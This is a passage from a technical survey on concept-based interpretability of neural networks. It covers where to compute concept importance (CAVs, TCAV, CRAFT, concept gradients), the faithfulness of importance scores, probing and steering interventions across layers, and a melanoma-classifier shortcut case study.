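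The proof for deletion and insertion uses matroids, a tool from combinatorics. Removing any group of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions. The best group of any size therefore contains the concepts with the largest contributions, so a single list sorted by contribution is best at every step. For C-μFidelity, the sum of the scores in a group equals the drop in the logit, apart from a scale and a constant, so the correlation is 1.

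The gradient fails in the example because it doesn't reflect that the image contains three times as much grass as stripes. At this layer the gradient is the same for every image, which is also why a single CAV can only score 0 or 1 there. Multiplying the gradient by the concept's strength in each image restores the differences between images. Sobol indices fail because they discard the sign of a concept's contribution. With an affine readout, the index of concept $i$ is $c_i^2/\sum_j c_j^2$, so the fence ranks above the stripes although it counts against "zebra". CRAFT measures importance with Sobol indices, so its measure is not optimal by these tests at the penultimate layer.

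At earlier layers, a perfect ranking may not exist. Suppose the rest of the network computes $\max(u_1, u_2) + u_3$, which takes only one ReLU, and the concept strengths are 5, 5 and 3. The logit is 8. The best single concept to remove is the third, which lowers the logit to 5, while removing either of the others alone changes nothing. But the best pair to remove is the first two, which lowers the logit to 3. No ranking can put the third concept first and also have the first two concepts in the top two places.

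### Measured faithfulness at different depths

Fel and colleagues ran the three tests on eight importance methods at the end of each of the four stages of a ResNet-50. On average, the methods did better on all three tests toward the end of the network. The factorization also scored best at reconstructing activations in the last layer, and Fel and colleagues conclude that finding concepts and ranking their importance both work best there.

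This is good evidence that importance scores predict the effect of removing a concept more accurately at late layers, but weaker evidence that late layers give better explanations. The tests measure how well simple scores describe the part of the network after the chosen layer, and that part becomes simpler as the layer gets closer to the output. At the logits, there would be nothing left to describe, so a method could do perfectly on all three tests even though the only "concepts" left would be the classes.

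### What "optimal" leaves open

The theorems concern the reconstructed activation, not the original one. If $r$ is the part that the factorization fails to reproduce, the network's actual logit is

$$b + \sum_i c_i + w \cdot r$$

In the ResNet-50, NMF's relative error was 0.57, so $r$ was more than half as long as the activation. The effect of $r$ on the logit could still be small if $r$ is nearly perpendicular to $w$, but the theorems don't require $r$ to be. The tests can't detect this effect because they start from the reconstruction.

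The ranking also depends on how finely the method divides the concepts. Suppose a second run on the zebra image splits grass into green grass, which contributes 7, and dry grass, which contributes 5. Stripes, with 6, still rank second, but now they rank above dry grass. If a third run splits grass into two equal parts of 6, all three concepts tie for first place. Each ranking is optimal for its own set of concepts. NMF generally doesn't have a unique solution, so the ranking can change between runs even if the number of concepts stays the same.

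A correct contribution also doesn't explain how the network computed the concept's strength. We can't tell from a score of 12 for grass whether earlier layers responded to blades of grass, the color green or an open horizon. Finding out requires examining those layers, where the theorems don't apply.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, show that concepts ranked the same way can still differ in how easy they are to understand. They trained a linear ImageNet readout on each of six vision transformers and used gradient-times-input to pick important sparse-autoencoder concepts from the last representation. Participants saw where a concept was active in example images, then clicked where they expected it in a new one. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a supervised transformer and 71 for DINOv2, a model of similar size trained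 without labels. Participants were nevertheless most confident when describing DINOv2's concepts. All the concepts came from the end of the network and mattered to the predictions, so these properties alone do not make a concept easy to understand.

### Why CRAFT goes back to earlier layers

Concepts found at late layers can be hard to interpret because the network has already merged several things into one. Fel and colleagues connect this to neural collapse, in which the activations of each class converge to a single point. If the collapse were complete for the crops as well, every row of $A$ would be identical, so a single direction would reproduce the whole matrix and the only concept to find would be the class. The method finds several concepts at late layers only because the crops' activations still differ somewhat.

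When users can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT recursively splits it into sub-concepts. It selects the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer, and repeats the factorization on those activations.

Suppose crops of a parachute's canopy have the activation (5, 0) at an earlier layer and crops of its harness have (0, 5), but both kinds of crop have (4, 4) at a later layer. The later layer yields one concept whose crops confusingly mix canopies and harnesses, while the earlier activations of the same crops yield two separate concepts.

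Fel and colleagues tested whether this helps people. In one experiment, participants looked for the odd one out among five crops, four of which shared a concept. In another, they saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the original concept or the sub-concept.

| Participants | Found the odd crop, original concept | Found the odd crop, sub-concept | Preferred the sub-concept |
|---|---|---|---|
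| 36 machine learning experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| 37 laypeople | 61.1% | 67.0% | 75.0% |

The improvement in finding the odd crop was statistically significant for laypeople but not for experts. Both groups clearly preferred the sub-concepts, but a smaller set of similar crops is likely to look more coherent however one obtains it. A fairer comparison would also split the concept at the original layer. If people liked those sub-concepts just as much, the benefit would come from the splitting and not from the earlier layer.

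The guarantee also no longer holds with recursion, because the sub-concepts' effects pass through nonlinear layers and their contributions don't add up. Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses, make more sense here because they account for interactions between concepts. Fel and colleagues also warn that directional derivatives become noisier the farther a layer is from the output.

### Methods that build on the penultimate layer

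*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 theorems to justify using gradient-times-input at the penultimate layer. The paper tests whether concept explanations help someone predict a text classifier's answers, a property known as simulatability. Language models, used in place of human participants, read explanations and examples of the classifier's answers, then predict its answers for new texts.

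Across 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini, NMF ranked first among the discovery methods, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis. PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation. Every method used the same importance score at the same layer, so an optimal score can't make up for concepts that are hard to communicate. The explanations made a clear difference only when Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". With real names, the language model probably solved the classification task without using the concepts.

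Poché and colleagues didn't compare layers. They acknowledge assuming that the findings from image models carry over to text. For DistilBERT, they use the first token's vector. As with RoBERTa, the theorems don't cover that vector if the classifier's head contains a nonlinearity.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model changes the classifier. It converts a trained network's activation into a list of concept strengths and fits a new linear readout to those strengths alone. Each logit is then exactly a sum of concept contributions, with no leftover $r$. But the explanation is exact only for the new classifier, which can disagree with the original whenever the original used information outside the concepts. The bottleneck also can't recover a concept that the network has discarded by the layer it reads from. ConSim's version keeps the original readout and applies it to the reconstructed activation,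 so the leftover is again the difference between the two classifiers.

Linearity also makes a stricter kind of guarantee possible. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, look for a set of numbers in the penultimate activation that is enough to fix the prediction, whatever values the others take. Here a "concept" is simply one number in the activation, whether or not a person could interpret it. Let $c$ be the predicted class, $k$ a rival, and $\Delta_q$ the difference between their readout weights for number $q$. If all activations lie between 0 and 1, the smallest possible lead of $c$ over $k$ when only the numbers in set $S$ are fixed is

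$$(b_c - b_k) + \sum_{q \in S} a_q\Delta_q + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_q)$$

If this is positive for every rival, the set guarantees the prediction. The method starts with all the numbers and removes them one at a time, as long as those left still guarantee the prediction.

Suppose there is one rival, the biases differ by −1, the weight differences are (3, 2, −1), and the activation is (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). Fixing only the first number in the activation gives a worst-case lead of −1 + 2.7 − 1 = 0.7, so that number is enough by itself. Fixing only the other two gives −1 + 1 − 0.2 = −0.2, which is not enough.

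In practice the sets are large. On a task with cats, dogs and birds, the smallest sets that Hoarau and colleagues found contained 354 of the 512 numbers on average, and removing numbers in a less careful order left 434. One likely reason is that the worst case lets the other numbers take any values between 0 and 1, including combinations that no real image produces. Because 354 numbers are too many to inspect, the method turns them into a heatmap over the image, but the guarantee applies only to the activation, not to the highlighted pixels.

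The guarantee also required changes to the network. Hoarau and colleagues added a sigmoid to keep the activations between 0 and 1. After training, they replaced the network's two-layer head, which contained a ReLU, with a newly trained linear readout, so the explanation describes the network with the new readout.

### Do people understand late concepts better?

The few recent comparisons of layers don't show a steady improvement toward the output. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters and a separate group of 16 non-experts judged sparse-autoencoder concepts from every layer of a vision transformer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Concepts from early and late layers generally scored higher than those from the middle. Many middle-layer concepts were real but hard to name, such as the narrow space between two objects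 or the vanishing point of a scene.

How researchers present a concept affects these ratings. Early concepts often respond to a small pattern, like an L-shaped corner, which is hard to spot if raters see only whole images. The same study found early concepts consistently interpretable when its displays marked the patch that activated them most. *FaCT* (2025), a study with 38 volunteers, found that showing which parts of the image mattered raised the ratings of concepts that people had found hard to interpret from images alone, and that it helped more at earlier layers.

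Chiaburu and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It read descriptions of image patches along with a concept's activation on each, wrote a short explanation of the concept, and then used this explanation to predict the concept's activation on new patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For DINOv2 on photographs of birds, the average scores were:

| Layer | Sparse-autoencoder concepts | Single numbers in the activation |
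|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.299 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.397 | 0.277 |
| 8 | 0.297 | 0.238 |
| Final | 0.349 | 0.276 |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more interpretable, but the autoencoder scores rise, fall and rise again across layers. The results come from one model and one dataset. They compared the language model's scores with those of 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62. The comparison covered only two concepts and 14 images, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

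Ratings of a concept's clarity also don't measure whether it helps people predict what a network will do. CRAFT's main experiment tested this by having people study a network's decisions together with explanations and then guess its decisions on new images. Their accuracy was 1.53 times that of people without explanations when the network used a biased cue to tell huskies from wolves, and 1.15 times for fossil leaves. For two kinds of fox it was 0.87 times, so the explanations seem to have made people's guesses less accurate. Neither this experiment nor ConSim varied the layer, so they don't show whether concepts from the penultimate layer help people predict a network's behavior better than concepts from earlier layers do.

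## Choosing a layer for a given question

A concept score describes one layer, so the right layer depends on what the user wants to know. The table covers five common questions. For each question, the last column gives a result that would count against the chosen layer or the score computed there.

| Question | Suitable layers | Reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the final decision weigh? | The penultimate layer | The logit is an affine function of this activation, so no later step can change a concept's effect | Held-out accuracy for the concept is close to chance there |
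| Where does a concept first become readable? | Every block, in the trained network and in an untrained copy | Only a full curve has a visible starting point | The untrained copy has the same rise |
| Does a texture or a position matter? | Early and middle layers, before any pooling | Pooling removes position, and late layers may keep less detail within a class | A CAV for stripes on the left responds equally to stripes on the right |
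| Does the model use a shortcut? | Several layers, up to the logits | The network may register a feature early and discard it later | Adding the feature to an image, or removing it, leaves the output unchanged |
| Does the effect differ between inputs? | A layer with at least one nonlinearity between it and the logits | At the penultimate layer, the gradient is the same for every input | Sensitivities vary as much between repeated CAVs as between inputs |

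The evidence on depth is mixed for textures, so it helps to compare accuracy across layers before choosing one. For positions, Nicolson and colleagues check a CAV from a convolutional layer directly by reshaping it into the layer's grid and computing the length of the part at each position. When all the example images had a red object on the left, the values were large on the left side of the grid and near zero on the right. In a network trained to recognize "striped triangles on the left", the concept "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while the score for "stripes on the right" often didn't differ from chance.

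The last question in the table has an exception, because the penultimate layer can still show how much stripes contribute to the zebra logit for each photograph. Gradient-times-input multiplies the shared gradient by the strength of the stripes in that image. Testing whether extra stripes would raise the logit for some zebras and lower it for others requires an earlier layer.

### Several layers or only the last one

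Nicolson and colleagues advise building CAVs at several layers, because each layer may represent a different version of a concept. Aslam and colleagues make the penultimate layer the default when the user wants to analyze only the network's final block. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups address different questions. The penultimate layer is enough for finding out what information the readout uses, but not for following a concept through the network. Aslam and colleagues report that the further back a layer is, the more its scores differ from the penultimate layer's.

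The two recommendations conflict over the final block. Aslam and colleagues call testing the four layers before the penultimate one redundant. But both groups found that the scores for stripes change abruptly at the second-to-last block of a ResNet-50, which lies within that range.

They also disagree about what causes the variability. Aslam and colleagues attribute it mainly to the classifier that produces the CAV, and using the difference of means instead made scores steadier on most of their datasets. The classifier can't be the whole explanation, because Nicolson and colleagues found that even directions optimized to match across layers did not match exactly.

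For a single audit, testing a few more layers seems better, because the shortcut saved less than a third of the running time. The saving matters more for methods that recompute concept scores for every batch during training, a use Aslam and colleagues have in mind.

### Removing and adding a concept

A sensitivity is a prediction about a tiny step. An intervention test makes a real change to an activation, runs the rest of the network and measures the output. To remove a direction $v$ of length one, the researcher replaces the activation $a$ with

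$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes amnesic probing, which uses such removals to find out whether a model needs a property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a full test with four parts. The property must be present, removing it must lower performance, the drop must be larger than the drop from removing an equal amount of random information, and adding the property back must bring performance close to its original level.

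Removing one direction rarely removes the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two numbers. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. If the later layers use the first copy, the output collapses even though the layer still contains $y$. If they use the second copy, the output doesn't change, even though the model depends on $y$.

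Jiang found the same problem in small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, composing permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. In one network, the original probe was 98.7% accurate before the removal, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate after it.

Deleting a single probe direction can make it seem that a network hardly uses a property when it in fact relies on it. A better test is to fit probes and remove their directions repeatedly until a new probe does no better than chance, then delete all of those directions at once. In the bit-string and permutation tasks, deleting a single direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while deleting equally many random directions removed less than 4%.

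This method has two limits. On the bracket task, probe accuracy stayed above chance even after the procedure removed 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions, and random deletions of that size also did serious damage. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a property removed from an early layer can often be read again at a later one, which suggests that a nonlinear trace survived.

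The opposite test, adding a direction, also needs controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* compares the concept's direction with a random direction and with one from a probe trained on shuffled labels. Both controls use the same layer, strength and step length as the concept's direction.

A model may use a concept even if adding the concept's direction to its activations has no effect. *Stories in Space* (2026) edited a layer where probes were close to their best accuracy, but the edit faded within a few layers. The same kind of edit persisted to the output when it was applied over a range of layers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested language models on grammar and found that adding a probe's direction changed nothing at any strength. Replacing one input's entire activation with another's did change the models' behavior, but only at certain layers. Those layers evidently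 contained information the models used, though not along the probe's direction.

A probe's weights can point away from the concept because they also compensate for noise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the relation for one common type of probe, linear discriminant analysis:

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the means of the groups with and without the concept, and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-group covariance. The two directions are the same only in special cases, such as when the noise is independent and equal in every dimension. The difference of means is usually more natural for an intervention, because it is the average change that accompanies the concept.

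The reliability of an intervention can depend on the layer. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how completely each intervention method changed the target property and how much it changed other properties. No method was reliable at every layer. Linear methods worked better in later layers, and nonlinear methods in early and middle layers. Removing a property was much less reliable than switching it to a different value. If a linear edit has a larger effect in later layers, part of the increase may come from the method working better there.

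### Why the most readable layer may have little effect

Researchers often intervene at the layer with the highest probe accuracy. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on three models that process text, sound and images. At each layer, they measured how accurately a probe identified emotions. They then added an emotion's direction to the activations while the model generated text, and a separate classifier rated the emotion in that text. Layer numbers in the table start at zero.

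| Model | Number of layers | Most accurate probe | Largest effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | Layer 27 | Layer 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | Layer 25 | Layer 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | Layer 10 | Layer 19 |

In the Qwen model, adding the direction for joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, as much as adding a random direction did. Adding it at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15. The 26-fold difference that Wang and colleagues emphasize is between layer 27 and edits at four layers at once, which raised the probability by 0.55.

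Probe accuracy was somewhat useful for choosing a layer, since its correlation with the size of the effect across layers was between 0.36 and 0.55. The MiniCPM result is weak evidence for a favorable layer, because even edits at four layers had no detectable effect on joy in that model.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit works best where the concept is already readable and enough layers remain to act on it. They express this as a product of two terms, each with a threshold fitted separately for each model. The formula predicted the best layer exactly in the Qwen model, but was off by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. Because two thresholds were fitted to predict only one peak per model, the close predictions for Qwen and Phi-4 are not strong support for the formula.

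The explanation may not apply to image classifiers. A CAV at the penultimate layer can point along a class's readout weights, in which case a step along it changes that class's logit directly, without further layers.

Removal tests also point to different layers. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a more precise way to remove a concept and used it to erase parts of speech from BERT, one layer at a time. The erasure had little effect on word prediction up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers. The older method of repeatedly removing probe directions had its largest effect at layer 6, so the layer identified also depends on the removal method.

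In the bracket task, Jiang found that the probe on a fine-tuned language model, Pythia-160M, was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%. But removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 19 points over four training runs. Removing a single direction measures how much each layer relies on that direction, not on the concept as a whole.

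When probes are 100% accurate at every layer, their accuracy can't guide the choice of layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such probes for Chameleon-7B, where an intervention at layer 5 had a clear effect. In a second model, BAGEL, the probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer, but interventions at the layers expected to matter had no specific effect. When several layers are within half a percentage point of the best accuracy, Jiang takes the earliest, so that chance differences between training runs don't determine which layer is chosen.

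### Correlated concepts

Intervening on a concept can mislead if its direction also captures another concept. To address this, *ICON decomposition* analyzes all the concepts together and estimates the share of variation in a layer's activations that each one explains after accounting for the others and the outcome.

The first step uses partial least squares, a statistical method that finds a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and a weighted sum of the concept labels that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts this pair from the data and finds another, until a new pair adds almost nothing. The second step divides each pair's variation among the concepts, starting with the one with the largest weight. It credits that concept with all the variation it can explain, and each later concept with whatever more it explains. The shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 100%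 at every layer, so users can compare layers directly.

In one experiment, the researchers compared two skin cancer classifiers, one trained on images without a microscope-like frame and one trained with the frame pasted into 40% of the melanoma images. Early layers encoded the frame in both models, so checking only an early layer would have flagged both. In the model trained without the frame, it had disappeared by the fourth layer before the logits, while in the other model it kept a large share all the way to the logits.

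The test images can also make a concept falsely appear important to a model. The researchers tested the clean model on images in which the frame's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the frame less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, whereas the importance assigned by a linear probe rose to as much as 12%.

A second case involved a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy. In ICON's analysis, the share explained by the participant's sex grew steadily toward the output, where it was the largest of any concept. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked several health measures highly too. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. This drop supports ICON's result much better than a comparison of scores could.

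The rule for dividing shared variation is a convention, and it can hide a concept that the model uses. Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 and a layer encodes their sum, with equal weight on each. Either concept alone explains 90% of the variation in the sum, so ICON would assign 90% to one and 10% to the other. Chance variation in the sample would determine which concept gets the 90%.

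ICON also assumes that layers encode concepts linearly. A large unexplained share can mean that an important concept is missing from the list or that the layer encodes a listed concept nonlinearly, and ICON doesn't distinguish the two. The paper recommends examining several layers, checking the unexplained share, and confirming any suspected shortcut with a separate test.

### When no single direction fits

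Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), point out that a readout can separate the classes even if no hyperplane separates a concept. Suppose a layer places tigers, lions, zebras and cows at the four corners of a square, in that order. A readout can identify all four classes, but the two striped ones are at opposite corners, so no hyperplane separates them from the other two, as in the XOR example. This happens only because the four class means lie in a plane. If they spanned three dimensions, a hyperplane could separate any two of them from the others.

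They instead describe a concept by a region, not a direction. The classifier labels a new activation by its distance from the examples with and without the concept, so the region can consist of several separate clusters. They tested this method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it.

The region classifier was substantially more accurate on held-out examples than a linear one, especially in the last layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar use Cover's theorem to argue that the gap grows because later layers have fewer dimensions. But Cover's theorem is about fitting a given set of points, so it doesn't by itself explain accuracy on new ones. The later layers may also gather each class into its own cluster, which suits a classifier based on distance.

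TCAR, the score for these regions, is the fraction of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the concept's region. At the penultimate layer, it correlated at 0.86 with the true share of birds in each class that showed an attribute, compared with 0.52 for the TCAV score. TCAR contains no gradient, so it measures how often the concept appears to be present, whether or not the readout uses it. Its higher correlation therefore doesn't make it a better measure of what the model uses.

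Concept gradients keep the connection to the output. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the linear classifier with a nonlinear function $g$ that predicts the concept from the activation. With $h$ as the class logit, they define

$$\text{CG}(a) = \frac{\nabla g(a) \cdot \nabla h(a)}{\lVert \nabla g(a) \rVert^2}$$

This estimates how much the logit changes per unit of change in the concept. Suppose the concept is $g(a) = a_1^2$ and the logit is $h(a) = 3a_1^2 + a_2$, so each unit of the concept adds 3 to the logit. At the activation (2, 0), the gradients of $g$ and $h$ are (4, 0) and (12, 1), which gives 48/16 = 3. At (−2, 0), they are (−4, 0) and (−12, 1), which again gives 3. A fixed CAV along $a_1$ would give sensitivities of 12 and −12 for these two inputs, and so a TCAV score of one half.

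Bai and colleagues also propose choosing the latest layer from which a nonlinear model can still predict the concept as well as possible. To find it, they copy the trained network and retrain its last layer to predict concepts. They then retrain one more layer at a time, moving backward, until accuracy stops improving.

Choosing an earlier layer than necessary is risky because an early layer may contain several copies of the same information. In Jiang's example, if the logit depended on the first copy and $g$ on the second, the two gradients would be perpendicular and the concept gradient would be zero.

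They tested the rule on bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes. For each image, they ranked the attributes by importance and counted how many of the bird's actual attributes were in the top 30.

| Network | Best result with CAVs | Best result with concept gradients | Best layer for concept gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 73.5% | 98.2% | Second-to-last block |
| ResNet-50 | 61.5% | 97.8% | Second-to-last block |
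| VGG16 | 72.2% | 97.6% | A late convolutional layer |

CAVs performed best at the last layer, where concept gradients performed worst. The two methods are equivalent there because only a linear step remains. For these attributes, a user would therefore choose the last layer for linear CAVs and a slightly earlier layer for a nonlinear concept model.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The paper's introduction reports a gap of only 6% between the two methods' best results. A method also scores better on the test for ranking attributes the bird has, whether or not the classifier uses them, and $g$ was trained on labels for those same attributes.

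### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues studied a case in which the obvious choices of layer all looked reasonable. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions, and it reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images. They wanted to know whether the model relied on medical signs or on accidental features of the photographs.

For the medical signs, the researchers used derm7pt, a collection of images with expert labels for 12 concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. They labelled three possible shortcuts themselves: dark corners, dark borders and the presence of a ruler. They fitted each CAV using 70 images of the concept and repeated the fit 30 times.

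The CAVs for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate (chance is 50%) with random images as the contrast. Nicolson and colleagues then used images that the experts had marked as lacking the feature, for example lesions without any streaks. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, still below the 80–90% for the shortcuts.

Accuracy was better with the new contrast images, but the CAVs of opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, were often more similar to each other than to any others. They should point in nearly opposite directions. Nicolson and colleagues suspect the shared contrast set. If CAVs are computed as a difference of means, and the average activations for regular, irregular and absent streaks are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the average for absent streaks from each of the other two gives vectors with a cosine of 0.5. Both CAVs then largely represent the presence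 of streaks. Contrasting regular streaks directly with irregular ones would better test the medical distinction.

The TCAV scores did not reveal this. They were similar with either contrast set, many agreed across layers, and irregular features appeared to raise the melanoma logit, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical CAVs supports a meaningful interpretation. When a CAV represents the wrong concept, testing more layers does not correct the error.

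This also weakens one of the tests by Aslam and colleagues, who used the same two image collections and pooled "absent" images into a single contrast set. The high agreement they found between late layers on skin lesions may be partly due to a direction that several of their CAVs shared.

The layer did matter for the shortcuts, dark corners and dark borders. Their accuracy dropped in later layers, probably because those layers retain less information about position. In earlier layers, the CAV for dark corners had its largest values in the corners of the grid, as expected, but the CAV for dark borders had its largest values only along the top, which suggested a bias in the example images. Randomly flipping these images improved the CAVs' accuracy and made more of the TCAV scores significant.

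After this correction, there was weak evidence that the model is sensitive to dark corners. It remained unclear whether the model is sensitive to rulers, because the ruler's score was above the random baseline at one block in the third stage of the ResNet and below it at the last block of the fourth. The accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so accuracy was no reason to trust one over the other. Comparing the melanoma logit for the same lesions with and without a ruler in the picture would test this without choosing a layer.
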